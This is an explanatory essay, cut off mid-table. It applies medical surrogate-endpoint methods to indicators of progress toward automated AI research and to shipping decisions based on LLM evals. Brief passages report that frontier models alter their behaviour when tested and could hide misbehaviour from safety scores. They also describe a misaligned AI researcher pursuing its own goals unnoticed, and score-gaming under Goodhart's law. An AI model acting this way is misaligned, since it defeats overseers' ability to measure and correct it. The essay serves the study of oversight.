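# Validating Intermediate Indicators of Progress Toward Automated AI Research

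## What an intermediate indicator is meant to predict

Automated AI research is AI research and development (R&D) that AI systems carry out with little or no human work. OpenAI has announced that it wants a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028, and the leading companies already use their own best models to help build the next ones. People planning for this in companies and governments want to know how close it is and what effects it will have. Direct evidence on these questions arrives late or is hard to interpret, so people look at earlier measurements, such as benchmark scores, staff surveys and the length of task a model can finish. Medicine has the same difficulty. A drug trial that waits for deaths can take years, so doctors often measure blood pressure or tumour size instead, and there are decades of evidence on where that worked and where it failed.

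### The work that AI would take over

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the research institute GovAI, divides AI research into four stages. Researchers first choose ideas, such as a new training technique that might improve performance. They then design experiments, which mostly means writing and debugging code and gathering data. Next they run the experiments, which can be as simple as starting a program, though large ones have to be spread over many machines and watched for signs of failure. Finally they analyse the results and use them to choose the next ideas. Alignment research, the effort to make AI systems pursue what their developers intend, goes through the same stages.

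The stages take very unequal amounts of time. Owen (2024), in *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D*, spoke to eight researchers, who described hypothesis generation and engineering as equally vital but said that engineering was slow and hypothesis generation fairly quick. One of them guessed that a model able to implement well-defined experiments would automate 60% of their working time. Even if that work then took no time at all, projects would finish at most 2.5 times as fast, because the other 40% would take as long as before (Amdahl's law). Another interviewee, asked about the same kind of task, estimated the saving at "hours or days in a multi-month project".

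"Automation" also covers a wide range, from a researcher asking a chatbot for hypotheses to teams of artificial researchers carrying out every stage. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), the report of an expert workshop that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology held in July 2025, uses the term for anything in that range that speeds up the work. In early 2026, Google said that AI wrote 50% of its new code. A figure like this belongs somewhere in the middle of the range, and it does not show who chose what to build.

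### Three outcomes that people run together

A claim that AI is "close to automating AI research" may be about what a system can do, how fast the field advances, or what kind of systems the research produces. Evidence about one of these outcomes can be poor evidence about another.

The first thing an indicator might be meant to predict is whether a system can do the research unaided. Toner and colleagues arrange the necessary skills as a ladder, with software and hardware engineering at the bottom, followed by conducting experiments, ideation, and finally strategy and leadership. Full automation requires the top rung, and they warn that evidence about the upper rungs may appear only shortly before full automation does. In January 2026 they knew of no benchmark (a fixed set of graded tasks) for either of the top two. As a partial remedy, they suggest measuring how long models take to get from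 the first rung to the second, which gives some indication of when they might reach the last. The lower rungs have plenty of benchmark scores, but Chan and colleagues point out that a raw score can show that automation is getting closer without showing how far away it is.

Whether AI progress in fact speeds up is a separate matter. A system could manage every stage alone and leave the pace much as it was, if the supply of computing power for experiments were the real limit. Conversely, people with good AI tools might double the pace while a human still directed every project. Toner and colleagues describe four ways things could go:

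- AI does a growing share of the work, and a productivity gain of perhaps 20% compounds to tenfold, a hundredfold and beyond.
- Automation spreads in the same way, but each improvement yields too little to drive the next, and capabilities level off.
- Some activities resist automation and hold back everything else.
- Progress keeps calling for new kinds of human contribution, so people stay central even if the field moves very fast.

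The early data look much the same in all four, with AI taking on more tasks and staff getting more done. Each camp at the workshop could also explain away awkward evidence. When models struggled to use a mouse and keyboard, one side saw a limit on their general intelligence and the other saw bad software tooling that someone would soon fix. Toner and colleagues conclude that new data on automation may not settle the dispute in advance, and that a large acceleration could happen inside companies with few visible effects outside. Researchers also cannot compare OpenAI's progress with what it would have achieved without AI. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers about the feedback loop in August and September 2025, but such interviews record what well-placed people expect rather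 than the actual pace.

The remaining outcome is whether the resulting systems are aligned. Waiting to find out is unwise, because a misaligned system that does AI research could use its position to serve its own goals before anyone noticed. Testing for alignment early is also hard. Frontier models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them and adjust their behaviour, as Chan and colleagues note, so good test results may overstate how well a model behaves elsewhere. They suspect that safety research may be harder to accelerate than capability research for this reason. It is obvious when a program fails to run, but a higher safety score could mean either that the model has become safer or that it has become better at hiding what it does.

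### Indicators and surrogates

An *indicator* is any intermediate measure that someone reads before the outcome of interest is known. In medicine the usual word is biomarker. *Biomarkers and Surrogate Endpoints*, from the US medicines regulator, the FDA, describes a biomarker as a defined characteristic that doctors measure as a sign of health, disease or response to treatment. A *surrogate* is an indicator that people use in place of the outcome to make a decision. The *true outcome* is what the decision is about, which in medicine is whether people feel or function better, or live longer.

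Blood pressure is a textbook example of an intermediate indicator, and stroke is an outcome it predicts. A nurse can measure systolic pressure, the higher of the two numbers, in a minute, but strokes are rare and slow to accumulate. *Pharmacological blood pressure lowering for primary and secondary prevention of cardiovascular disease* (Adler, Agodoa and colleagues, 2021) pooled 48 randomised trials with 344,716 participants. After a median of just over four years, only 4.0% of them had suffered a stroke, so a trial that counts strokes has to be large and long. The paper also found that each 5 mm Hg reduction in systolic pressure cut the risk of stroke by 13%, and that bigger reductions brought proportionally bigger benefits. Because of this link, a regulator can accept lower blood pressure as evidence of fewer strokes. An indicator used this way in place of the outcome is called a surrogate,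 and 45% of the new drugs the FDA approved between 2010 and 2012 were approved on the basis of one.

Even the link between blood pressure and stroke is weaker than commonly thought. In *Is blood pressure reduction a valid surrogate endpoint for stroke prevention?*, Lassere, Johnson and colleagues (2012) found that across 18 trials, variation in how much treatment lowered systolic pressure explained about 41% of the variation in how much it lowered the stroke rate. For diastolic pressure, the figure was 64%. A drug can also affect the body in ways the surrogate doesn't capture. According to the FDA, this is the usual reason a surrogate that worked in one setting has misled doctors in another.

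The indicators proposed for AI research fall into six families. *Task tests* give a model predefined problems from AI work, such as fixing a bug or reproducing a published result. *Productivity measures* estimate how much more researchers and developers get done when they use AI. *Research-judgment tests* check whether a model can pick the idea or experiment most worth trying. *Whole-project tests* give a model an open research question and have experts judge the finished work. *Company data* cover activity inside the laboratories, such as headcount, spending on computing, and how often a human reviews AI output. *Safety scores* measure how often a model misbehaves in tests, or how well a training method prevents misbehavior.

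Most of these appear among the 14 metrics that Chan and colleagues recommend tracking. Roughly, the tests of tasks, judgment and projects relate to what a system can do, productivity and company data to the pace of progress, and safety scores to alignment. Benchmarks tend to show progress before company data do, because company data reflect real use and a capability has to exist before anyone adopts it.

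### Forecast, trigger, target

How strong the link between indicator and outcome has to be depends on what someone does with the indicator.

The least demanding use of an intermediate indicator is forecasting. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) contains a parable about a person deciding in the morning whether to take an umbrella. The person needs only a good guess about rain, because carrying an umbrella does not change the weather. A ministry that watches benchmark scores to plan its hiring is in a similar position. The scores do not have to cause the outcome, as long as they have moved with it in the past and continue to do so. Even this requirement is hard to meet for AI research, because nobody has yet seen full automation and the past record covers only its early stages.

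A trigger is a commitment to act when the indicator reaches a set value, for example by tightening security or halting a training run. Several AI companies already treat the ability to automate AI R&D as a trigger in their safety frameworks, which are their policies for handling severe risks. A trigger needs everything a forecast needs, plus a threshold that can be defended. A safeguard that starts a year late may be worthless, even where a forecast that is off by a year may still be useful. Measures of how much automation is actually happening lack such a threshold. Anthropic has reported figures on staff productivity and on AI's role in its development work, but *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) records no proposal from the company for a value at which these figures would trigger limits.

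Acting on a prediction also changes what happens next, and the action can do harm even when the prediction is accurate. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* examines this problem in medicine. Suppose doctors withhold a gruelling treatment from patients whom a model expects to die soon. The model looks very accurate when those patients die, even though some of them would have lived with the treatment. So the evidence for a trigger has to cover the effect of the response as well as the quality of the prediction. For example, if a company responded to a rising automation score by cutting off outside safety researchers, that policy could be a mistake even if the score were correct.

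The most demanding use of an indicator is as a target, a number that people or AI systems try to raise. Goodhart's law applies to this use: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The British economist Charles Goodhart made the point about monetary policy in 1975, and this best-known wording is the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's.

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, separate four ways a measure can stop tracking its goal. First, picking the highest scorer also selects for luck, because part of any high score is error. Second, extreme scores may lie outside the range in which anyone checked the link between the measure and the goal. Third, someone may raise the score without advancing the goal. Fourth, another agent with its own goals may game the measure. Choosing among finished models by their scores is enough to cause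 the first two problems. Training a model to score well can also cause the third, and *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) has a simple example. Suppose longer answers tend to be better because informative answers run long. A system that learns to reward length will then get longer answers that are no better.

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) derives how strongly a measure must correlate with a goal for selecting on it to be safe. The paper models the measure as $M = G + \xi$, where $G$ is the true goal and $\xi$ is an error independent of it. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between $M$ and $G$, and let $\varepsilon = \sqrt{1/\rho^2 - 1}$, which is the size of the error relative to the spread of the goal. When large errors are fairly common, selecting a top fraction smaller than about $\varepsilon$ can be counterproductive.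 In that case, a correlation of 0.9, which is high in most fields, is enough to select roughly the top half, and 0.99 is enough to select the top 14%. Selecting the top 1%, as when a developer keeps the best of a hundred training runs, requires a correlation of 0.99995.

Those figures depend heavily on how the errors are distributed. If the errors are normally distributed, the safe fraction falls to about $\exp(-1/2\varepsilon^2)$, and a correlation of 0.99 would be good enough to choose one candidate in some fifty billion. We can't tell from the correlation alone which case applies. El-Mhamdi and Hoang show that with the thickest-tailed errors, further selection makes the true outcome worse.

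A trigger can become a target. If crossing a threshold means an expensive delay, developers have a reason to keep the indicator from crossing it, whether or not the danger has changed. A surrogate in a drug trial faces this kind of pressure from the start, because companies develop drugs to move it. This helps explain why the standard of proof in medicine is so high. In *Validated Surrogate Endpoint* (2016), the FDA-NIH Biomarker Working Group asks for a clear mechanism and, in most cases, several randomised trials in which the effect on the surrogate predicted the effect on the patient. Evidence that patients with better readings live longer can support a surrogate but generally cannot validate it alone.

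## How medicine tests a surrogate

Between 17% and 78% of randomised trials use a surrogate as a main outcome, depending on the disease and the definition of "surrogate", according to *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)* (Manyara, Davies and colleagues, 2024). Statisticians have proposed dozens of ways to check whether a surrogate can reliably stand in for the outcome that matters to patients. Most were developed in response to criteria that the biostatistician Ross Prentice published in 1989.

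### Prentice's criteria

When Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, took up the subject, researchers used the word "surrogate" for almost any convenient measure that correlated with the outcome they cared about. Prentice proposed something much stricter. A measure is a surrogate only if a test for a difference between treatments on that measure is also a valid test for a difference in the true outcome. Let $S$ be the surrogate, $T$ the true outcome and $Z$ the treatment a patient receives, and let $f(S \mid Z)$ be the distribution of $S$ among patients on treatment $Z$. The definition is then

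$$f(S \mid Z) = f(S) \iff f(T \mid Z) = f(T).$$

In words, the treatment leaves the surrogate unchanged exactly when it leaves the true outcome unchanged.

To make this something a researcher could check, Prentice added operational criteria. Buyse and Molenberghs (1998), in *Criteria for the Validation of Surrogate Endpoints in Randomized Experiments*, write them as four conditions:

1. $f(T \mid Z) \neq f(T)$: the treatment affects the true outcome.
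2. $f(S \mid Z) \neq f(S)$: the treatment affects the surrogate.
3. $f(T \mid S) \neq f(T)$: the surrogate predicts the true outcome.
4. $f(T \mid S, Z) = f(T \mid S)$: for patients with the same surrogate value, the treatment makes no further difference to the true outcome.

Nearly all the difficulty lies in the fourth criterion, which requires the whole effect of the treatment to pass through the surrogate. For example, if patients on a drug have fewer strokes than patients on placebo with the same blood pressure, the drug must be doing something that blood pressure doesn't capture, and the criterion isn't met.

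Few measures meet that standard. Prentice considers the disappearance of a tumour as a surrogate for survival. To qualify, both treatments would need to have the same death rate among patients whose tumours disappeared, and likewise among those whose tumours did not. This condition fails if one drug has a life-threatening side effect. It also fails if one drug partly shrinks more tumours than the other, because some patients whose tumours remain still benefit.

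Even defining the measure can be hard. Researchers in Seattle wanted to judge breast cancer screening by counting advanced cancers, which appear earlier than deaths. For the fourth criterion to hold, "advanced" has to be broad enough that women outside the category have almost no risk of dying of breast cancer. It also has to be narrow enough that screened and unscreened women inside the category die at the same rate. Broadening the definition makes the first requirement easier to meet and the second harder.

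A surrogate is also valid only for particular treatments. Blood pressure may work for comparing two drugs that lower it, but probably not for comparing two drugs that lower cholesterol. Prentice was "somewhat pessimistic" about surrogates in general, and cited a large prevention trial that had reduced blood pressure, smoking and cholesterol without the expected difference in deaths from heart disease.

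Even a measure that meets conditions 2 to 4 can fail the definition if it has more than two levels. Buyse and Molenberghs construct an example with 500 patients in each arm and a surrogate with three levels, where the risk of the outcome is 20%, 50% and 80%. The treatment moves 200 patients out of the middle level, half to the lowest-risk level and half to the highest. The treatment clearly changes the surrogate, but 56% of patients have the outcome in both arms. Prentice had excluded effects that cancel exactly, on the grounds that they would seldom arise.

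The fourth criterion is also nearly impossible to prove, because it requires a difference to be zero. A trial can provide evidence that a difference exists, but if it finds none, there may be no difference or the trial may have been too small to detect it. A surrogate is therefore more likely to pass when the trial is small.

### How much of the effect passes through

Freedman, Graubard and Schatzkin (1992), in *Statistical Validation of Intermediate Endpoints for Chronic Diseases*, tried to replace this pass-or-fail test with an estimate. Let $\beta$ be the effect of treatment on the true outcome, and $\beta_S$ the effect that remains after adjusting for the surrogate. The *proportion explained* is

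$$PE = 1 - \frac{\beta_S}{\beta}.$$

It equals 1 if nothing remains after the adjustment and 0 if the adjustment changes nothing.

Their example is a trial of cholestyramine, a cholesterol-lowering drug, in 3,806 middle-aged men who took the drug or a placebo for an average of 7.4 years. Heart attacks or deaths from coronary disease occurred in 8.8% of the placebo group and 6.9% of the treated group. On the log-odds scale, the treatment effect was −0.261, and adjusting for each man's cholesterol after one year reduced it to −0.131. The proportion explained is $1 - 0.131/0.261 = 0.50$. The remaining effect was no longer statistically significant, so the data were consistent with Prentice's fourth criterion. But the 95% confidence interval for the proportion ran from 0.07 to 5.91, so cholesterol might have accounted for as little as 7% of the benefit or for all of it. The upper end of the interval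 isn't a possible value for a true proportion.

A bigger trial would help only if it were much bigger. The effect of cholestyramine was about twice its standard error. Freedman and colleagues calculate that a trial with that ratio has about a 39% chance of showing that a surrogate explains at least half of the effect, even if the surrogate carries all of it. The chance rises to 92% when the effect is four times its standard error, but Buyse and Molenberghs point out that treatment effects that strong are rare. Researchers who already know a drug's effect on survival that precisely also have little need of a surrogate for that drug.

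Adjusting for the surrogate causes another problem, because it compares people who may differ in other ways. For example, a tumour that shrinks on placebo suggests mild disease, whereas some of the treated patients whose tumours shrank would not have seen this without the drug. If these two sets of patients survive for different lengths of time, the reason may be how ill they were to begin with.

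*Principal stratification*, which the statisticians Constantine Frangakis and Donald Rubin introduced in 2002, avoids this comparison. As Weir and Taylor (2022) describe it in *Informed decision‐making*, the method sorts patients by two potential surrogate values, $S(0)$ without the treatment and $S(1)$ with it. If the surrogate is tumour shrinkage, there are four groups: patients whose tumours would shrink with or without the drug, only with it, only without it, or not at all. A good surrogate must satisfy *causal necessity*, meaning that the treatment can change the true outcome only in patients whose surrogate it changes. Among patients with $S(0) = S(1)$, survival should therefore be the same with or without the drug.

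This is a clearer idea of what a surrogate should do, but nobody can see which group a patient belongs to. If a treated patient's tumour shrinks, it might have shrunk without treatment. Analysts have to rely on assumptions that the data can't test. Margueritte, Krijthe and colleagues (2026), in *Learning plug-in surrogate endpoints for randomized experiments*, find the same obstacle in most of the surrogate criteria in the literature. Even infinitely many randomised trials would not reveal how the effect on a patient's surrogate correlates with the effect on the same patient's outcome, because each patient takes only one of the two treatments.

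### Many trials instead of one

A randomised trial shows a treatment's average effect on the surrogate and its average effect on the true outcome. Buyse and Molenberghs proposed using the ratio of the two, the *relative effect*, in place of the proportion explained. But using the ratio from a single trial to predict the next drug's effect on the true outcome requires assuming that the ratio will be the same for that drug.

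Buyse, Molenberghs and colleagues (2000), in *The validation of surrogate endpoints in meta-analyses of randomized experiments*, extended the idea to many trials, so that the data could show whether the relationship holds from one treatment to another. For patient $j$ in trial $i$, a simple version of the model is

$$S_{ij} = \mu_i + a_i Z_{ij} + \varepsilon_{ij}, \qquad T_{ij} = \nu_i + b_i Z_{ij} + \eta_{ij}.$$

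$Z_{ij}$ is 1 for patients on the new treatment and 0 for the rest. So $a_i$ is the average effect of the treatment on the surrogate in that trial, and $b_i$ is its average effect on the true outcome. The terms $\varepsilon$ and $\eta$ are how far a patient's results are from their group's average.

The *individual-level association* is the correlation between $\varepsilon$ and $\eta$. It answers a doctor's question: does a patient with a better reading tend to do better? The *trial-level association* is the correlation between $a_i$ and $b_i$ across trials, which statisticians usually square:

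$$R^2_{\text{trial}} = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(a,b)^2}{\mathrm{Var}(a)\,\mathrm{Var}(b)}.$$

It shows whether a treatment that improves the surrogate more also improves the outcome more, which is what a regulator wants to know. Lassere and colleagues found a value of this kind, 41%, for systolic blood pressure and stroke.

Patient-level and trial-level associations can diverge widely, as they do in breast cancer. Some patients take drugs before surgery, and pathologists sometimes then find no cancer left in the tissue removed. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* (Buyse, Saad and colleagues, 2022) discusses a pooled analysis of 12 trials with 11,955 patients. Patients with no cancer left had events such as relapse or death at 0.44 times the rate of the others. Across trials, however, a treatment's effect on clearing tumours barely predicted its effect on later events (trial-level $R^2$ = 0.03, 95% interval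 0 to 0.25).

Buyse and colleagues explain how this can happen. A treatment may affect survival by a route that bypasses the surrogate, as a toxic drug does. Patients with milder disease also tend to do well on both measures, which creates a correlation between the two regardless of the treatment's effect. Finally, doctors adjust later treatment based on the surrogate. If they give stronger drugs after surgery to patients with some cancer left, those patients may catch up, and the advantage of the better first treatment disappears. This can eliminate the trial-level association even when the surrogate is a cause of survival.

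Other surrogates do pass. In 8 trials of drugs that target HER2, a protein that drives some breast cancers, the time a patient lives without the disease returning predicted overall survival. Across the trials' 21,480 patients, the individual-level correlation was 0.90 and the trial-level $R^2$ was 0.85. It took about 6 years for 20% of patients to relapse or die and about 13 years for 20% to die, so the surrogate could cut the wait for a result roughly in half.

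A high $R^2$ can also drop over time. In advanced colorectal cancer, the time until the disease gets worse had a trial-level $R^2$ of 0.98 across 10 trials from a period with few follow-up drugs. A later analysis of 22 trials put it at 0.46. Buyse and colleagues suggest that effective later treatments weaken the link, because survival then depends more on what happens after the cancer progresses. A drug with a new mechanism raises a similar doubt, because none of the past trials tested anything like it.

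One direct way to test a surrogate is to use it to predict a trial result that is already known. Bujkiewicz, Thompson and colleagues (2015), in *Bayesian meta‐analytical methods to incorporate multiple surrogate endpoints in drug development process*, do this for each trial in turn. They remove the trial's true-outcome result, predict it from that trial's surrogate and all the data from the other trials, and check whether the real result falls inside the predicted range. This is a fairer test than fitting a line to all the points and judging how well it fits, but it still only covers treatments similar to those already in the collection.

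Suppose the surrogate passes, and a new drug improves it slightly. $R^2$ alone doesn't show whether that improvement is large enough to predict a benefit in the true outcome. In 2006, Tomasz Burzykowski and Marc Buyse introduced the *surrogate threshold effect*, which Weir and Taylor describe as the minimum effect on the surrogate needed to conclude that the treatment also improves the true outcome. A modest improvement in the surrogate is enough if treatment effects on the surrogate and the true outcome are closely related, but if the relationship is weak, the threshold may be larger than any effect a drug has achieved.

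### The surrogate paradox

A surrogate can do worse than fail to predict a benefit. Suppose a drug raises a protective marker by 2 units, and each unit lowers a patient's risk of death by 1 percentage point. Through the marker, the drug lowers the risk by 2 points. But the drug also strains the heart, which has nothing to do with the marker, and this adds 3 points. The total is

$$2 \times (-1) + 3 = +1.$$

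In the *surrogate paradox*, a drug improves a marker, and improving the marker protects patients, yet the drug kills more people than it saves. This has happened with heart drugs, including the antiarrhythmics in the CAST trial and the cholesterol drug torcetrapib. The paradox also means that the "proportion explained" is no longer a valid proportion. With a total effect of +1 and an effect outside the marker of +3, it is $1 - 3/1 = -2$.

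The paradox can occur without a side effect. Suppose a drug raises the marker by 3 units in half the patients, but the marker has no influence on their risk. In the other half, each unit of the marker lowers risk by 1 point, and the drug reduces the marker by 1 unit. On average, the drug raises the marker by 1 unit and raises risk by half a point. A higher marker lowers risk on average, but the drug still raises risk because it increases the marker only in patients whose risk doesn't depend on it.

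*Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* sets out three questions that the epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele suggested for judging the risk of the surrogate paradox. Might the treatment do harm by a route outside the surrogate? Might something else explain why the surrogate and the outcome go together? Might the treatment move the surrogate in different people from those in whom the surrogate affects the outcome? Someone who knows the biology may be able to answer "probably not" to all three, but that is a judgment statistics alone can't supply. *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* reports that neither of the two main families of formal surrogate tests fully rules out the paradox.

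### From drug trials to changes in AI products

*When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, published in October 2026 by Mårten Schultzberg of Spotify, applies the trial-level method to software. It concerns companies that keep changing products built on language models. For each change, they can run an *eval*, an offline test that scores the model's output on a fixed set of tasks, or an *A/B test*, in which randomly chosen users get the new version and the rest keep the old one. Evals are quick and cheap, while A/B tests measure what the company cares about, such as whether a customer's problem was solved. The eval score is the surrogate, the A/B test result is the true outcome, and each product change corresponds to one drug trial.

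Companies usually validate an eval by checking that its grades agree with human grades, or that it ranks different models as people would. Neither check tests whether the eval predicts the effects of changes. Schultzberg proves that meeting Prentice's criteria doesn't establish this either, because validity within each trial and validity across trials are logically independent.

To see why, suppose that in every A/B test the change affects users only through a score measured on each of them, so that all of Prentice's criteria hold. Some changes raise the score by 1 and others by 2. Whatever the gain in score, half the changes raise the true outcome by 1 and half lower it by 1, because the link between score and outcome differs from one change to the next. The size of the gain in score then doesn't help predict whether the next change will help or harm. Now suppose that every change moves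 the average score and the average outcome by the same amount, while individual users vary on both for unrelated reasons. The gain in score predicts the gain in outcome perfectly. But a user's own score is only a noisy sign of which version the user had, so the version still helps predict that user's outcome even when the score is known, and the fourth criterion fails.

A company that wants to know the trial-level $R^2$ has to estimate it from a log of past changes, and noise makes the estimate too low. The running example in the paper is a customer-support agent. Across changes, the true effects on the eval have a variance of 4 (in percentage points squared) and the eval's measurement error adds a variance of 1. So only $4/(4+1) = 0.8$ of the variation in the log is real. The true effects on the live outcome have a variance of 0.09 and the A/B tests add another 0.09, so half of that variation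 is real. If the true $R^2$ is 0.6, the log will show

$$0.8 \times 0.5 \times 0.6 = 0.24.$$

A team that trusted the 0.24 might abandon a useful eval. Schultzberg corrects the estimate by subtracting the known error variances before calculating $R^2$. In simulations with 200 past changes, a true $R^2$ of 0.5 and as much noise as signal, the uncorrected estimate averaged 0.13 and the corrected one 0.53.

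The correction assumes that errors in the eval are unrelated to errors in the A/B test, but they can be correlated if a team scores the same user sessions for both. In a simulation where the errors had a correlation of 0.5, the estimated $R^2$ was 0.98 when the true value was 0.60.

More data does not help if the judge is biased. Many evals use a language model as the judge. Suppose an update raises the true share of good answers from 63% to 65%. The judge wrongly passes 5% of bad answers from either version. It passes 90% of the old version's good answers but, because the style has changed, only 87% of the new version's. The overall pass rate then falls from 58.55% to 58.30%, so a real gain of 2 points looks like a loss of a quarter of a point. Adding more tasks would only make the team more certain of the wrong answer. People have to grade a sample from both versions to find the bias.

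It also matters which changes go into the log. Suppose one kind of change tends to lower both the eval score and the live outcome by 3 points, and another tends to raise both by 3. Within each kind, the two effects vary by about a point and are unrelated. Pooling the two kinds gives an $R^2$ of 0.81, even though the eval can't be used to distinguish good changes from bad ones of the same kind. Schultzberg considers the extreme case to be the common practice of validating a benchmark across models of very different ability. Such a benchmark may rank weak and strong models correctly but fail to predict the effect of a small change to one of them.

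### Ship, test or kill

Once a team knows the relationship, it can decide which changes still need an A/B test. Let $x$ be the gain that a new change shows on the eval. The team picks an error rate, say 5%, and then follows a rule:

- Ship the change if, given $x$, the probability that its live effect is zero or negative is at most 5%.
- Kill it if the probability that its live effect is positive is at most 5%.
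- Otherwise, run an A/B test.

With the support agent, the average change gains 0.5 points on the eval and 0.05 points on the live outcome. If both effects follow a bell curve, the shipping threshold takes a few lines to work out:

1. The covariance between the two true effects is $c = \sqrt{0.6 \times 4 \times 0.09} = 0.465$.
2. The observed eval gains have a variance of $A = 4 + 1 = 5$, which includes the measurement error.
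3. The best prediction of the live effect is therefore $0.05 + \frac{0.465}{5}(x - 0.5)$, so each extra point on the eval is worth about 0.093 points live.
4. The variance left over around that prediction is $v = 0.09 - 0.216/5 = 0.0468$, a standard deviation of 0.2163 points.
5. For the risk of a useless or harmful change to be 5%, the prediction must lie 1.645 standard deviations above zero, at $1.645 \times 0.2163 = 0.356$ points.
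6. Solving for the eval gain that gives this prediction:

$$s^* = 0.5 + (1.645 \times 0.2163 - 0.05) \times \frac{5}{0.465} \approx 3.79.$$

A change has to gain about 3.8 points on the eval before the team can ship it without a live test. The same calculation in the other direction gives a kill threshold of about −3.9. The 3.8 is the surrogate threshold effect again, except that it also accounts for noise in the new measurement. Schultzberg takes the name from Burzykowski and Buyse. At a 10% error rate, doubling the eval's standard error from 1 to 2 points raises the threshold from 2.94 to 5.18. A more precise eval would bring it back down, but a longer log of past changes would not.

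The threshold also depends heavily on $R^2$, as these results for the support agent show:

| True $R^2$ | Error rate | Ship above | Shipped | Killed | Sent to A/B test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 5% | 6.28 | 0.5% | 0.1% | 99.4% |
| 0.6 | 5% | 3.79 | 7.1% | 2.5% | 90.4% |
| 0.9 | 5% | 2.35 | 20.3% | 11.1% | 68.6% |
| 0.6 | 10% | 2.94 | 13.7% | 5.8% | 80.5% |

An $R^2$ of 0.6 is higher than systolic blood pressure achieves for stroke, but nine in ten changes still need a live test at the 5% rate. Most changes are small, and the eval is too uncertain to predict whether a small change will improve or worsen the outcome.

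These thresholds assume that the team knows the true averages and variances, but in practice it has to estimate them. Schultzberg simulated 1,000 logs at each of several sizes. When the logs held 100 past changes, the share of shipped changes that did no good exceeded the 5% limit in a fifth of the logs. With 400 past changes, the share exceeded the limit in 6% of the logs. Software companies can accumulate logs of that size, but automated AI research has far fewer comparable cases.

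The bell-curve assumption matters too. In another simulation, one change in five came from a hidden group with a weaker link between eval and outcome. The estimate of $R^2$ was nearly right, but 26% of shipped changes did no good, when the limit was supposed to be 10%.

The paper's one application to real data uses the archive of Upworthy, a website that tested different headlines for the same article on randomly chosen readers. Schultzberg took 183 headline changes, each from a separate test. A small OpenAI model, GPT-4o-mini, scored every headline from 0 to 100 for how clearly it told readers what they would get. The live outcome was how often readers clicked. After correction for noise, $R^2$ was 0.023, and the shipping threshold at a 10% error rate was 134 points, although the largest possible gain was 100. Under the rule, all 183 changes would have gone to a live test.

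The eval measured the wrong thing, since people don't necessarily click on a clear headline. Both measures were fairly precise, so noise was not the problem. Because the mismatch was so obvious, the result is little evidence about whether better-chosen evals can predict live outcomes. It does show that the rule can prevent shipping based on a precise but irrelevant score. The evidence that the rule leads to safe shipping when the score is relevant comes only from simulations.

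### Why decisions based on a surrogate need random audits

Before a team adopts the rule, every change in its log has both an eval result and a live result. Afterwards, the team runs live tests only on changes with middling eval scores. It ships the best-scoring changes without a live test, so it no longer learns how they turn out. Schultzberg proves that the remaining data are compatible with any failure rate among those shipped changes, from 0% to 100%. Drug regulators run a similar risk when they approve a drug based on a surrogate, and for the weaker grades of surrogate they ask for a later trial that measures the true outcome.

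The remedy is to run A/B tests anyway on a random sample of the changes the team plans to ship. The sample has to be random because a team that audits only the changes it doubts learns nothing reliable about the rest. An audit need not delay a launch, since the company can ship the change and keep a small share of users on the old version for comparison. In the running example, at a 10% error rate, shipped changes should improve the live outcome by 0.38 points on average, and the team can check the audit results against that figure.

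Schultzberg simulated what happens when people learn to raise the score without helping users. From the seventh period on, true eval gains beyond 2 points reduced the live outcome. The team kept shipping about 19 of its 150 changes per period, and about 31% of these, or six per period, did no good, against the promised limit of 10%. The team was still running A/B tests on changes with scores in the middle range, but monitoring those tests revealed the problem in only 1.7% of simulations. Randomly auditing 40% of shipments revealed it in 96%, typically three or four periods after it began. A stricter threshold would not have been enough, because once the problem began, even a change with the best possible score had a 21% chance of doing no good. The team therefore had to go back to testing every change on users.

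## Heart drugs that improved the marker and raised deaths

In the 1980s, doctors often gave rhythm drugs to heart attack survivors, hoping to prevent sudden death. The drugs suppressed irregular beats, but a randomised trial found that patients on either of two of these drugs died more than twice as often as patients on placebo. The same problem, called the surrogate paradox, appeared in 2006 with a drug that raised HDL, the "good" cholesterol, but also increased deaths.

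### Irregular beats after a heart attack

A damaged heart often produces ventricular premature beats, which are extra beats that start in the lower chambers before the next normal one is due. Fleming and DeMets report in *Surrogate End Points in Clinical Trials* (1996) that arrhythmia in these chambers was associated with an almost fourfold increase in the risk of cardiac death, particularly sudden death. A causal link was plausible because sudden cardiac death usually begins with a chaotic rhythm in the lower chambers, and an extra beat at the wrong moment can set one off. Echt, Liebson and colleagues report in *Mortality and Morbidity in Patients Receiving Encainide, Flecainide, or Placebo* (1991) that arrhythmia also predicted death independently of how well the heart pumped, so it seemed to be more than a sign of a badly damaged heart.

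Three new drugs, encainide, flecainide and moricizine, suppressed abnormal heartbeats well. The FDA approved them for life-threatening or severely symptomatic arrhythmias, although nobody had tested whether reducing arrhythmias reduced deaths. Eventually, more than 200,000 Americans took them each year.

Earlier trials of heart-rhythm drugs were inconclusive. A study record from Washington University in St. Louis lists the possible reasons: the wrong drugs, too few patients, the wrong patients, or a treatment that didn't affect mortality. Researchers ran a pilot study with 502 patients to compare several drugs. The full Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) began in June 1987 at 27 centres, with a plan to randomise 4,400 people, according to Veeva's registry entry, *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*.

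Patients needed at least six premature beats an hour and few or no symptoms to enter the trial. Before randomisation, they all knowingly took one or more of the drugs in a run-in period while doctors looked for one that worked. A portable heart recorder showed how well each drug suppressed the beats. 2 Minute Medicine's *The CAST trial* gives the required reduction as 80–90%. By the end of March 1989, 2,309 people had started the run-in. The drugs had suppressed the arrhythmia in 1,727 of them (75%), and only these patients were randomised to the active drug or a placebo.

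The trial's first paper, *Preliminary report* (1989), gives the results for encainide and flecainide after an average of ten months:

| Outcome | Drug (730 patients) | Placebo (725 patients) | Relative risk |
|---|---|---|---|
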